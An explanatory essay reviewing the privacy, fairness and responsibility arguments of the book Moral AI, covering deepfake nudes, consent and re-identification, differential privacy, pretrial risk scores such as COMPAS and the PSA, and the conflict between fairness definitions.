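# Privacy, fairness and responsibility in Moral AI by Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer

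## The book, its authors and how it argues

*Moral AI And How We Get There* (2024) is an introduction to the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) by Jana Schaich Borg, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Vincent Conitzer. Pelican, an imprint of Penguin Books, published the hardback on 8 February 2024 and the UK paperback on 6 November 2025. The book has separate chapters on whether AI can respect privacy, whether it can be fair, and who is responsible when it causes harm. These chapters rely on a definition of AI, a list of values and a general remedy that the authors set out elsewhere.

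Schaich Borg works mainly in neuroscience and data science, Sinnott-Armstrong in philosophy and ethics, and Conitzer in computer science and game theory. Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong hold posts at Duke University. Conitzer, formerly at Duke, directs a laboratory on cooperative AI at Carnegie Mellon University and also works at the University of Oxford. Before the book, the three had studied together how to build human morality into a machine, the subject of the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Machine Morality* podcast. They say in the preface that no single field could handle the ethical problems of AI. They also list their funders, including OpenAI, and say that no funder is responsible for the content.

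### What counts as AI, and how it learns

The authors adapt their definition of AI from a US statute, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. They define AI as a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments "with sufficient reliability". They added the reliability condition. In their view, the system is artificial because it is a machine, and its reliable pursuit of objectives is supposed to make it intelligent.

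This definition is deliberately very broad. Schaich Borg and colleagues hold that many of the ethical problems arise whether the AI is an ordinary industrial tool or a future system with human abilities, and that most of their proposed solutions do not depend on how intelligent a system is. So a photo-editing app, a risk score for defendants and a self-driving car can all count as AI and be discussed together.

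The breadth has helped the book age well. According to Szczęch (2025), in *Sztuczna Inteligencja*, a chapter-by-chapter Polish review, the first chapter ends with a list of abilities that AI still lacks, including common sense, planning in several steps and learning from few examples. The list describes the systems of 2023, and the point about planning in particular no longer holds. But little in the chapters on privacy, fairness and responsibility depends on it, since a crude system can leak personal data or misjudge a defendant as easily as a sophisticated one.

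Those chapters do depend on how modern AI learns from data. To build a system that predicts which patients will need intensive care, for example, developers collect records of past patients and their outcomes. They start with a mathematical model that contains many adjustable numbers and use it to make a prediction for each record. A training procedure then measures how far each prediction is from the recorded outcome and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developers test the model on records that weren't used in training, and if it does well, they apply it to new patients. Nobody has written down the rule the finished system uses to sort them. Large language models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained in a similar way on enormous amounts of text, but they learn to predict the next word instead of a medical outcome.

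This procedure leads almost directly to several moral problems. Schaich Borg (2021) stresses in *Four investment areas for ethical AI* that AI needs large datasets to be accurate. This gives companies a reason to collect and trade personal information. Removing that information from a system can be very hard. *Moral AI* notes, for example, that once developers have trained an image generator on artists' work without permission, it is difficult and sometimes impossible to make the system "forget" those images.

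A trained model also reproduces the biases in its data. Moral AI describes a real system for predicting the need for "high-risk care" that strongly favoured White patients over Black patients who were just as ill, because its training data was biased. Because the learned rule is spread across a great many numbers, people may struggle to find out why a system went wrong, let alone who was at fault.

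### The values at stake and the thesis

Moral AI opens with good and bad news about AI in eleven areas, from transport to the environment. In transport, an autonomous car takes Steve Mahan, who is blind, around Santa Clara, but Joshua Brown died in 2016 when a Tesla in Autopilot mode could not tell a white truck from a bright sky. In law, a program reads contracts for a fraction of a lawyer's fee, but a court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison partly because of a risk score from a proprietary algorithm. The authors think one should be both optimistic and pessimistic about AI, sometimes about the same technique.

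From these cases they draw a list of basic moral values with which AI interacts:

- safety, as with autonomous weapons, robot surgeons, or future systems that humans might fail to control;
- equality, as with risk assessments based on race, wealth and gender, or job losses that widen economic inequality;
- privacy, as when the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica used the data of up to 87 million Facebook users without their knowledge;
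- freedom, which AI can extend (Mahan's car) or restrict (surveillance that impedes movement or religious practice);
- transparency, as with the Loomis score and programs that grade job applicants or student papers;
- deception, as with deepfakes and AI-generated fake news in elections.

Szczęch points out that deception is hardly a value and that the authors presumably mean freedom from it. It is also odd that the list omits responsibility, to which they devote a whole chapter. They say that the list is incomplete and that a single use of AI may involve more than one value. Risk scores for defendants, for example, raise a question of equality when they treat groups differently and a question of transparency when nobody can inspect how they work.

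Moral AI's thesis is that people can typically build and use AI safely and ethically if they deal thoughtfully with these kinds of problems. The thesis is hard to dispute because it is so general. Someone who wants to halt AI development could accept it and reply that companies under commercial pressure will not be thoughtful enough. The interesting questions are therefore whether anyone can meet the condition for each value, and what would make companies and governments try.

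### How the chapters proceed

The first chapter covers what AI is, and the second covers safety. The third, fourth and fifth cover privacy, fairness and responsibility, and make up a little over a third of the main text. The sixth is about building human moral judgment into AI, with the authors' own research on kidney allocation as the example, and the seventh is about what to do.

Judging from Szczęch's summary, the three middle chapters follow the same method. The authors present a concrete case, separate concepts that people run together in everyday speech, weigh the considerations on each side, and end with guarded optimism. In the privacy chapter, the case is DeepNude, an application that produced fake nude images from photographs of clothed people, and the authors compare several definitions of privacy. In the fairness chapter, they distinguish three kinds of justice and discuss scores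 that American courts use in deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial. In the responsibility chapter, they consider everyone who might be responsible for the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018.

The authors are more optimistic about privacy and fairness than about responsibility. They conclude the privacy chapter by saying that AI development is compatible with privacy and that people are taking steps to reduce violations. The fairness chapter ends with research on removing bias and on interpretable AI, meaning AI built so that people can follow how it reaches its outputs. The authors give no verdict on responsibility. They warn that when responsibility is unsettled, there is less incentive to improve AI systems, victims are harder to compensate, and people can shift the blame onto the AI.

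### The five calls to action

Research in progress is reassuring only if it changes the products people use. Schaich Borg argued in 2021 that it mostly does not, citing mounting evidence that published principles for ethical AI, and the technical tools meant to carry them out, had little effect on the AI that companies made. Schaich Borg (2022), in *The AI Field Needs Translational Ethical AI Research*, compared this gap between discovery and practice with similar ones in medicine and ecology, where researchers had built subfields to study how practitioners come to adopt laboratory results. The book's last chapter draws on both articles.

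According to Szczęch, the authors trace the problem mostly to how organizations work. Ethical principles are not law, so nobody has to follow them. Developers are not trained to make decisions with moral and social consequences. The available tools do not address poor communication between the people who make AI and the people who use it, or the pressure of time and money inside companies. A firm wants a profitable product quickly, and once it has one, its staff extend the product instead of fixing its ethical faults. There is also no agreed measure for monitoring the moral impact of an AI product.

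The authors respond with five calls to action:

1. Scale up the tools for developing moral AI.
2. Share knowledge about good practice in putting moral AI to work.
3. Provide training in the ethics of AI.
4. Engage with the people who use AI.
5. Put public policies on moral AI in place.

The authors intend the training for designers, product managers, marketers and executives as well as programmers, according to a review by Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education programme at the University of Texas. Ethics Unwrapped also notes that they want to overcome the "fail fast and fail often" culture of start-ups, at least where morality is concerned.

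The first call may seem odd given the finding that tools have had so little effect. Schaich Borg addressed this in a 2021 article, which had four areas for investment where the book has five calls. She argued that the areas depend on one another and that society has to deal with them together. A tool for detecting bias does little in a company where nobody has the training to interpret its results or the time to act on them. This is plausible, but a company can ignore any of the first four calls, and the authors themselves trace the failure of earlier principles partly to their being voluntary. If they are right, a good deal depends on whether the public policies in the fifth call are binding.

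### Criticism and praise

Szczęch agrees that the last chapter achieves the aim stated in the preface, to offer "actionable suggestions" for encouraging innovation while reducing AI's moral harms. But the reviewer finds no such concrete guidance in the rest of the book, and also has deeper complaints.

One objection is that the authors never name the ethical theory behind their basic values. The omission may be deliberate. According to Ethics Unwrapped, they observe in the sixth chapter that philosophers disagree about how to make moral decisions and that following rival theories would give an AI contradictory instructions. Safety, privacy and equality are compatible with most theories anyway, and authors who hope to persuade engineers and legislators lose little by not choosing one. The objection has more force when the values conflict. Suppose a court could predict reoffending more accurately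 by gathering more personal data about defendants. The court could not work out from a list containing both safety and privacy how much of one to give up for the other.

Szczęch also complains that the authors blur the difference between AI as a tool, the process of making it and how people use it. They often write about AI as though it were a conscious, autonomous agent, although they explicitly decline to discuss whether AI is conscious. The chapter titles partly support this complaint. "Can AI respect privacy?" sounds like a question about a machine's character, but the people who collect the data make most of the decisions that matter. The complaint doesn't fit the responsibility chapter well, though. Its title separates AI from its creators and users, and by Szczęch's own account the authors consider the driver, the developers, the company, the state government and the AI one by one.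 The book's closing line, "AI is just along for the ride—for now," also leaves humans in charge.

The distinction also matters for fairness. Szczęch holds that bias in a dataset is in itself a morally neutral cognitive error, and that moral assessment begins when somebody trains a system on it. A developer who does so knowingly or negligently is guilty, while one who does so unwittingly must correct the fault but may not be to blame. This usefully separates harm from blame, but the claim that bias in a dataset is morally neutral is doubtful. Data about people often record how other people treated them, and that treatment may have been unjust long before anyone trained an AI on the data.

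Szczęch also finds the book superficial. The authors promise in the introduction to discuss whether AI is really intelligent, whether it can be conscious or creative, and which tasks it can perform, and Szczęch says they fail to do so. This criticism is fair on consciousness, because they say a few pages later that they will sidestep the question. It is too harsh on the tasks, since Szczęch's own summary of the first chapter includes their long list of what AI cannot do. A better example of superficiality is in the fairness chapter, where the authors ask whether AI recommendations violate retributive justice (fairness in matching punishment to wrongdoing) but, by Szczęch's account, do not develop the question.

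Other readers were warmer. Nature called the book "a stimulating analysis of moral dilemmas in AI", in a line quoted on Penguin's page for *Moral AI*, and singled out its snippets of good and bad news. Ethics Unwrapped strongly recommends it as accessible and "thorough without being exhaustive", and finds the last chapter very useful. But its review gives privacy, fairness and responsibility only two sentences, saying that the chapters are well done but that others have covered the same ground. Szczęch also thinks advanced readers will find little new in the first five chapters, and cannot tell whom the book is for, since beginners need the basics but the calls to action are aimed at developers who already know them.

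## Privacy as control over information about oneself

The privacy chapter of *Moral AI* begins with DeepNude, a fake-nude app that an anonymous developer put on sale in 2019. The developer had trained it on nude photographs of other women, so the body it gave the woman in a user's photograph was only a guess. After press coverage, the developer withdrew the app within days, but copies kept circulating. According to Szczęch, *Moral AI* treats the case as objectification that violates both privacy and dignity.

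Moral AI compares definitions of privacy and emphasizes control. Schaich Borg and colleagues hold that people have privacy to the extent that they control whether others can observe them, interfere with them, learn particular things about them or identify them. People lack privacy when they have no control over information about those parts of their lives. This is a version of the control account, which defines privacy as a person's control over information about themselves.

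Freedom from interference, for instance in choosing whom to marry, is usually called decisional privacy. The first half of the definition in *Moral AI* covers both this and information privacy, but the second half covers only information privacy. Register, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, set decisional privacy aside and discuss only information privacy, which they think AI affects more immediately.

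### Does a fake image take away privacy?

DeepNude does not fit easily under a definition of privacy as control over information about oneself. If a hacker steals a real nude photograph, the victim loses control over a fact about her body, but someone who uses DeepNude learns no such fact because the app fabricates the image.

A defender of the control account could first reply that the original photograph is itself personal information, and that control covers how others use it as well as who sees it. This is true, but it doesn't explain why the wrong is so serious. Someone who draws an unflattering cartoon from the same photograph also uses it without permission, but that is less serious.

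The other reply appeals to self-presentation. Register and colleagues note that control matters partly because it lets people influence how others evaluate them. A convincing fake takes that influence away, whether or not it is accurate. But so does a false rumour, which most people would call defamation rather than a breach of privacy. The reply also explains little of what is wrong with a fake that everyone knows is fake, which can still humiliate the person in it. Dignity seems to explain more of the wrong here than privacy does, because someone has made a sexual object of a woman who never agreed to it. Schaich Borg and colleagues mention both dignity and privacy, so they can accept this, but it makes DeepNude an odd introduction to a chapter about control over information.

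Rival accounts of privacy don't clearly do better. On an access account, people lose privacy when others actually acquire information about them. The fake gives nobody true information about the woman's body, so on this view it doesn't reduce her privacy.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that the flow of information should follow the norms of the setting it came from. According to Register and colleagues, such a norm specifies whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what type of information it is, and the rule for passing it on. A doctor who tells a stranger about a patient's illness breaks the rule of medical confidentiality. Similarly, a woman who shares a holiday photograph with friends does so under an unspoken rule about what they may do with it, and a friend who uploads it to DeepNude breaks that rule. The theory has the advantage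 of identifying a breach at the moment of uploading, but it does not account for the sexual character of the result.

Legislators have acted without settling this question. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It covers computer-made images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones, although for fakes of adults prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm. Since May 2026 the Act has also required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. A DeepNude user who showed the picture to nobody would not break the Act, because it concerns publication. English and Welsh law goes further and, since February 2026, has made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone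 else to create one, even if nobody shares it. That offence is easier to justify by dignity than by control over information, since the image need not reach anyone else.

### Data that nobody has looked at

The control account faces a more general objection. Suppose a government agency stores everyone's phone records but no official ever opens the file on a particular person. That person has lost control over the records, so on the control account they have already lost privacy. Critics find this implausible and prefer an access account.

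AI makes the dispute harder to settle, because software can act on a file that no human reads. Register and colleagues therefore distinguish weak access, in which a person or system acquires the information, from strong access, in which some subject perceives or understands it. An algorithm that uses personal data to reject a mortgage application may have only weak access, but it still harms the applicant. This seems a good reason for Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer to keep control in their definition, since an account that required a human reader would miss many of the cases they care about.

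The idea of control needs some refinement. Menges (2024), in *The right to privacy and the deep self*, proposes that people have a right that others not make personal information about them flow unless the flow expresses, and does not conflict with, their "deep self", which is roughly what they really care about. On this view, someone could press a button that releases their data, and so exercise control in a thin sense, without the release expressing their deep self.

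### Surveillance and the market for data

*Moral AI* describes two ways AI threatens privacy. AI can expose people directly, and demand for training data can lead companies to collect information they otherwise would not.

Facial recognition is the main example of direct exposure. The software converts a face in a picture into a list of numbers, compares it with lists made from photographs of known people, and reports a match if two lists are close enough. Szczęch says the authors are especially concerned about cameras at protests and religious gatherings, where people may not want their attendance recorded. Guimarães (2025), in a review for a Portuguese journal, notes that the book also cites China's use of AI to monitor the Uyghur minority.

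Facial recognition can reduce people's privacy even when they march down a public street. A bystander who sees a thousand strangers usually cannot name them, but facial recognition can identify them and add each name to a permanent list. The definition in *Moral AI* covers this loss of privacy because it includes control over whether others can establish who one is. Contextual integrity also explains why identifying worshippers can violate their privacy: they expect other worshippers to see them, but facial recognition gives that information to the police as well.

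Users also expose information about themselves by volunteering it to chatbots. Register and colleagues cite early evidence that people may tell humanlike systems more than they would tell other people. Schaich Borg and colleagues mention that Microsoft and Amazon warned staff against giving ChatGPT sensitive information, in case it later appeared in the system's output.

The indirect threat comes from the market for training data, where companies can profit by keeping personal data indefinitely and selling it to developers. *Moral AI* cites a study of 21 smartphone apps, described by Guimarães, in which 19 sent data to about 600 internet domains in total, some of them continuously, even when nobody was using the app. The book uses such findings against people who say they have nothing to hide, and against the fatalistic view that using modern products requires giving up data. It also warns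 that a company that promises not to sell data may still share it.

AI is not the only cause of this trade, since advertisers were buying personal data long before chatbots existed. But the authors define AI broadly enough to include the systems that choose which advertisement to show someone, so their criticism can fairly cover much of the older market.

### Why consent fails

Privacy policies are supposed to give people control by asking for their agreement. Schaich Borg and colleagues say that most take about 8 to 12 minutes to read and that even experts find the language difficult. Almost nobody reads the policy for every app and website they use. At ten minutes each, someone who uses 60 of them would need ten hours to read every policy once, and more time whenever a policy changed.

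Reading privacy policies would not help much if people have no real choice. According to Szczęch, *Moral AI* points out that refusing can mean losing a service that has no alternative. A parent whose child's school communicates through a single app can understand the policy perfectly and still have to accept it. *Moral AI* concludes that consent does not protect people who don't realistically understand what they are choosing, or whom a company has manipulated into agreeing.

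Shorter policies and a right to refuse without losing the service would meet these complaints, but not one raised by Ignacio Cofone, a law professor who discussed his book *The Privacy Fallacy* on a podcast from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. Cofone argues that laws centred on individual consent and control are struggling to keep pace with AI, and that many of the most serious risks are relational. For example, if enough people let a company study their shopping and their health, the company can estimate the health of a customer who shared only their shopping. Nobody asked that customer about their health, and the other people could not consent on the customer's behalf. This is a problem for the control account as well as for the law. If privacy is control over information about oneself, other people's choices can reduce it, and a consent form cannot give individuals control over those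 choices.

### Why anonymization fails

The other common protection is to remove names from a dataset before sharing it. *Moral AI* argues that this fails too, because someone can match the records with other data to find out whom they describe, which is called re-identification.

In the 1990s, a Massachusetts agency released hospital records of state employees without their names, but with their postcodes, birth dates and sex. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, which had the same three details along with names, and used it to identify the record of the state's governor, William Weld.

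A rough calculation shows why postcode, sex and date of birth are so revealing together. The United States has about 330 million people and 40,000 postcodes. With 2 sexes and 29,200 possible birth dates (80 years of 365 days), there are about 2.3 billion combinations, so each has an average of 0.14 people. If people were spread evenly at random, the chance that nobody else shared a given person's combination would be e^(−0.14), or about 87%.

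In 2000 Sweeney used the 1990 census to estimate that 87% of Americans had a unique combination of postcode, sex and birth date. In 2006 Philippe Golle, another computer scientist, got only 63% using the 2000 census. One reason to expect a lower figure than an even spread of residents would give is that a large share of Americans live in populous postcodes. A postcode with 40,000 residents has 58,400 possible combinations of sex and birth date, so a resident's chance of being unique falls to about 50%. Even by Golle's estimate, most people are unique on these three ordinary facts.

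Location data is even more revealing. *Moral AI* cites research in which four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of people in a large dataset. The figure matches a 2013 study by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, who analysed 15 months of mobile-phone records for 1.5 million people. However, that study measured only whether each person's trail of locations was unique. To put a name to a trail, someone must already know where a particular person was on those four occasions, as an employer, a former partner or a company with a second dataset might. Szczęch's summary, that matching can identify almost everyone, is therefore right about what the data permits but assumes that the other data is available.

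These studies used tables of dates and places, but language models can now do something similar with ordinary prose. In January 2026 the computer scientist Tianshi Li examined interviews that Anthropic had stripped of identifying details and published the month before. Li selected 24 in which scientists described specific research projects, and had widely available language models search the web for matching publications. The models linked six of the 24 interviews to specific works, in some cases pointing to a single person.

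Simon Lermen and colleagues worked on a larger scale in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). They used a language model to extract revealing details from someone's posts, searched another collection for similar profiles, and then had a model compare the best candidates. They tested this method by linking Hacker News users to LinkedIn profiles and by matching separate parts of the same people's activity on Reddit. At its best, the method found 68% of the true matches while 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none at that level of precision. So that they could check the answers, the researchers chose Hacker News users who had linked the two accounts themselves. People who hide their identity carefully are probably harder to find. Even so, Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer now seem, if anything, not pessimistic enough about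 anonymization, since deleting the names and dates from a text leaves most of the clues in place.

### Are AI and privacy compatible?

Despite these failures, the authors answer yes. Szczęch's review, the fullest published account of the chapter, mentions no technical remedy that they offer in support. In *Lecture 25*, part of a university course on AI, Hasegawa-Johnson (2024) considers four candidate techniques and concludes that one fails, one works and two might work.

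Making the data coarser, so that each record looks like several others, fails to protect privacy. If the hospital records gave only a year of birth, the average number of people per combination would rise from 0.14 to about 52. But if all the patients who fit a neighbour's description have the same disease, the records still reveal the neighbour's diagnosis.

Differential privacy is the method that works. It mathematically guarantees that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result of an analysis by at most a factor of e to the power epsilon, a number the analyst chooses. If epsilon is 0.1, the factor is about 1.105. If a result had a 10% probability without someone's record, its probability with the record would be between about 9% and 11%, so anyone who sees the result learns very little about whether that person was in the data.

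Analysts achieve this by adding random noise. At this level of protection, the noise can shift a published count by about ten on average. An error of that size hardly matters for a city but makes the count useless for a clinic with a dozen patients. Developers can train an AI model in a similar way, by limiting how much any one record can affect the model and adding noise to each adjustment. This greatly reduces the risk that the model will reveal someone's training data.

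The two techniques that might work are federated learning, which trains a shared model while raw data stays on people's own devices or in each hospital, and homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. OpenMined's *Yes, privacy is worth the effort. Here's why* argues that combining these techniques with differential privacy would let researchers "answer questions using data we cannot see". It also argues that the technology is ready and only the incentives are missing. The missing incentives are a large obstacle, since the authors themselves describe a market that rewards collecting as much data as possible.

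Differential privacy and federated learning also have a limit that better incentives would not remove. Muehlhoff argues in *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination* that they protect people from re-identification, but profiling does not depend on re-identification. An insurer could train a model to predict depression from shopping habits, with full protection for everyone in the training data, and then apply it to a customer who was never in that data. By the definition in *Moral AI*, that customer loses some privacy, because the insurer has learned something the customer had no chance to withhold.

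So the compatibility claim is true if it means that people can build useful AI without exposing those whose data they use, as a hospital could when training a tumour detector on scans. It is much less secure as a claim about how companies and governments use the finished systems. For example, DeepNude's developer could have trained it with perfect differential privacy for the women in the training photographs, and it would have worked just as well on a stranger's holiday photo.

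## Fairness in AI risk scores used before trial

The fairness chapter of *Moral AI* discusses pretrial risk assessment, in which American courts use a score estimating how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. The score can affect whether the defendant goes home or to jail. It is based on patterns in other people's records, much like an insurer's prediction of depression from a new customer's shopping habits.

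Shortly after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant on a promise to return, require a deposit (cash bail) or order detention. Many judges see a risk score before deciding. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prominent tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of US jurisdictions use. The PSA uses the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history, but not race or sex. It scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and adds a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A local formula turns these results into a recommendation, which the judge may ignore.

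PBS Wisconsin reported on a hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, for a man who had three pending misdemeanour cases and had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail, and the defence wanted release on a signature. The official in charge thought it was a close call and followed the PSA in releasing him.

### How bias enters

According to Szczęch, *Moral AI* traces AI's bias against groups such as Black people, the poor, immigrants and women to stereotypes and to unequal representation in the data used to build AI.

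Unequal representation in the data matters when groups behave differently. The law professor Slobogin (2021) notes in *Preventive Justice* that women reoffend less often than men, apparently even when their other risk factors are the same. A tool built mostly on men's records will therefore overestimate women's risk. Developers can correct this by including sex as a factor, but then the tool openly treats men and women differently.

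Stereotypes enter risk scores through the police and court decisions recorded in the data. Risk tools learn from arrests and convictions because nobody has a full record of crimes. Surveys find that Black and white Americans use illegal drugs at similar rates, yet Black users are more likely to encounter the police and courts. A tool trained on arrests will treat that difference as a difference in risk. Leaving out race does not solve the problem, because the number of past arrests carries much of the same information. Better representation does not solve it either, since a larger sample of the same police records contains the same distortion.

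### Distributive justice and the meaning of "fair"

*Moral AI* assesses the tools against three kinds of justice. One is distributive justice, or fairness in how benefits and burdens are shared among people. The objection here is that a biased tool places more of the burden of mistaken detention on some groups than on others.

Judges are biased too, as *Moral AI* acknowledges, and this is the best reply to the objection that risk scores rely on biased arrest records. A judge without a score still looks at those records, as well as the defendant's clothes and manner. The useful question is therefore whether judges distribute mistakes more fairly with the tool or without it.

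Answering that question requires a definition of "fair", and Szczęch reports that the authors consider it a problem that information is lacking about which definition these systems use. The choice matters because reasonable definitions can conflict. Suppose that 50 of 100 defendants in group A would reoffend if released, as would 20 of 100 in group B. A tool flags as high risk 60% of those who would reoffend in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group would reoffend.

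| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Would not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 30 | 12 |
| Total flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged by mistake | 20 | 8 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

A tool's false positive rate is the share it labels high risk among people who would not reoffend. This rate is 20 out of 50 (40%) in group A and 8 out of 80 (10%) in group B. Although the tool is equally accurate for both groups in two respects, people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be labeled high risk in group A as in group B.

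The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the general relationship in 2017:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

Here p is the share of the group who would reoffend, v is the share of flagged people who would reoffend, and c is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. The false positive rate is 1 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 40% for group A and 1/4 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 10% for group B. If v and c are the same for both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ, unless the tool makes no false positives or flags no reoffenders.

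The developers could lower group A's rate to 10%, but only by giving up one of the other equalities. If 60% of flagged people must still be reoffenders, the tool could flag only about 12 people in group A and would catch 15% of that group's reoffenders instead of 60%.

This conflict was behind a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. The news organization ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled about 45% of Black defendants higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company replied that roughly 60% of those labelled higher risk in each group had reoffended, so a high score meant about the same for both. Both sets of figures were correct. The recorded reoffending rate was higher among Black defendants, so a tool that made errors could hardly have satisfied both standards.

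*Moral AI* mentions the Loomis case, in which the risk score came from COMPAS, in its introduction. Szczęch's summary of the fairness chapter does not mention COMPAS or the 2016 dispute, so it is unclear whether the chapter discusses either.

The law does not settle which standard to prefer. According to *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the US Supreme Court has held that a law is not unconstitutional just because it affects one race more than another. A gap like the one between 40% and 10% would therefore not be enough by itself to win a case. The Court has also interpreted equal protection to mean that people in similar situations should be treated similarly. Using a higher threshold for group A would narrow the gap, but two defendants with identical records could then get different labels.

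### Retributive justice and detention for future crimes

As Szczęch complains, the authors ask whether AI recommendations violate retributive justice, the matching of punishment to wrongdoing, without developing the question.

The argument that they do starts from the fact that no court has convicted a defendant who is awaiting trial, so jail time cannot be matched to a proven crime. A judge who detains someone because of a high score is acting on something the person has not done and may never do. In the example above, 20 of the 50 people flagged in group A would have stayed out of trouble.

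A narrower objection is that a score can depend on traits for which nobody deserves prison, such as being young or male. Slobogin describes a Virginia sentencing tool that recommends prison for a man under 21 with one prior conviction.

Slobogin defends risk assessment by arguing that risk and blame are separate questions. A parent's desertion, for example, may make an offender less blameworthy but more likely to reoffend. Slobogin also argues that retributivists themselves take account of things people did not choose, as when they favour lighter sentences for the young. The reply Slobogin considers best is that risk factors are only evidence of what a person will choose to do, not the reason for the sentence. At a trial, being near the scene of a crime is not blameworthy, but it can help to prove a blameworthy choice. On this view, youth and a criminal record can similarly be evidence of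 a future choice.

This reply is weaker for decisions made before trial. Slobogin is discussing people already convicted, whose crime justifies a range of sentences within which risk helps to determine the length. An unconvicted defendant has no such range. The comparison with trial evidence is also imperfect, because a trial concerns whether someone chose to commit a past crime, while a defendant can still decide not to commit the predicted one. Slobogin explicitly sets aside the stronger claim that risk is never a legitimate consideration in criminal justice.

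A better defence of pretrial detention is that it is regulation, not punishment. The US Supreme Court took this view in 1987, when it upheld the detention of dangerous defendants. Quarantine also confines people who have done nothing wrong. If the comparison holds, detention does not violate retributive justice, but it needs strict limits, as quarantine does.

Wenzelburger, Yeung and Hartmann (2025), in *Smart Justice?*, describe limits on preventive detention that the legal theorists Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner proposed. The state should have to prove a significant risk of serious harm and use the least restrictive measure that would work. It should also judge the defendant as an individual, not simply as a member of a group with some overall probability of causing harm. A risk score alone cannot meet this last condition, because it reflects only how people with similar records behaved.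 The moral problem predates the recent spread of algorithmic tools, since Wenzelburger and colleagues find that American courts were already detaining people preventively in the "tough on crime" era.

### Procedural justice and interpretable AI

Procedural justice is the fairness of the process used to reach a decision. According to Szczęch, *Moral AI* holds that AI recommendations violate it because the process behind them is too complicated to understand, and defendants have no practical way to challenge the result.

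Sometimes the obstacle is secrecy, as with COMPAS, whose maker treats the weights of its factors as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this in the Loomis case because the defendant could see the questions and the resulting assessment. Slobogin reports that it took sophisticated reverse-engineering to find that age, one of over a hundred factors, accounts for more than half of the score. This would have been useful to a young defendant's lawyer, since judges often treat youth as a reason for leniency. Legislators could solve this problem without any advance in AI by requiring disclosure.

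Other models are too complex for anyone to understand, even with full access. Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer hope that interpretable AI will help with these.

Whether using an interpretable model reduces accuracy depends on the alternative. Morin-Martel (2023), in *Machine learning in bail decisions and judges’ trustworthiness*, notes that a complex model built on New York bail data predicted significantly better than an interpretable one. But in 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid matched the accuracy of COMPAS with a simple formula that used only age and number of past convictions. Courts that bought COMPAS therefore gave up transparency for apparently little gain in accuracy.

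Morin-Martel favours accuracy where the two really conflict, arguing that it does more for public trust in judges. In a study Slobogin cites, people preferred human judgment in the abstract but switched to an algorithm when they learned it was more accurate. They liked the algorithm even more when they could see the factors it used. But public trust is only part of procedural justice. A defendant whose file contains someone else's conviction needs to see how that conviction affected the score, even if the tool is accurate on average.

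The complaint in Moral AI mostly doesn't apply to the PSA, because its factors and the way it combines them are public. But a defendant who can understand a score may still have no chance to contest it. In the Utah counties that Imai and colleagues studied, judges made the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing or any argument from the defendant or a lawyer.

An understandable score can still be unfair in other ways. Anyone can understand the Virginia rule about young men with one conviction, but that does not make it fair. A defendant can confirm that an arrest is on the record but may be unable to show that police would have ignored the same conduct in another neighbourhood. Publishing every detail of the tool in the worked example would not change its false positive rates of 40% and 10%.

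### Do the tools improve decisions?

The most influential evidence in favour of algorithms comes from a study of New York City by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, published online in 2017. According to Morin-Martel, they used 758,027 bail decisions from 2008 to 2013. They trained a model on defendants' current charge, criminal history, missed court dates and age, then tested it on 203,338 other cases. If the model had chosen whom to jail, the city could have had 14.4% to 24.7% less crime while jailing the same number of people, or jailed 18.5% to 41.9% fewer people with no more crime. The judges had released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. The researchers also found that the model could reduce both crime and the minority share of the jail population, which supports the reply that tools may distribute burdens more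 fairly than judges do.

These results come from simulations of a city where judges follow the model, but in practice judges can disregard it. The data are also incomplete because nobody knows how the people in jail would have behaved if released.

The Dane County experiment tested how seeing risk scores affects real judges' decisions. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early paper by Kosuke Imai's group on the experiment, court staff numbered cases in order of arrival and calculated a PSA score for each. The judge received the score only if the case number was even. This made the cases with and without scores alike on average, so any systematic difference in the decisions should be due to the scores. The experiment ran for two and a half years, until the end of 2019.

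In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. They counted a decision as mistaken if the judge imposed cash bail on someone who would have caused no trouble without it, or released someone without cash bail who then caused trouble. They could not observe how people given cash bail would have behaved without it, but randomization let them estimate how the scores changed the rate of mistakes. The cases with and without scores should contain about the same share of harmless people, so if judges who saw scores released a smaller share of them, those judges must have imposed unnecessary cash bail on a larger share.

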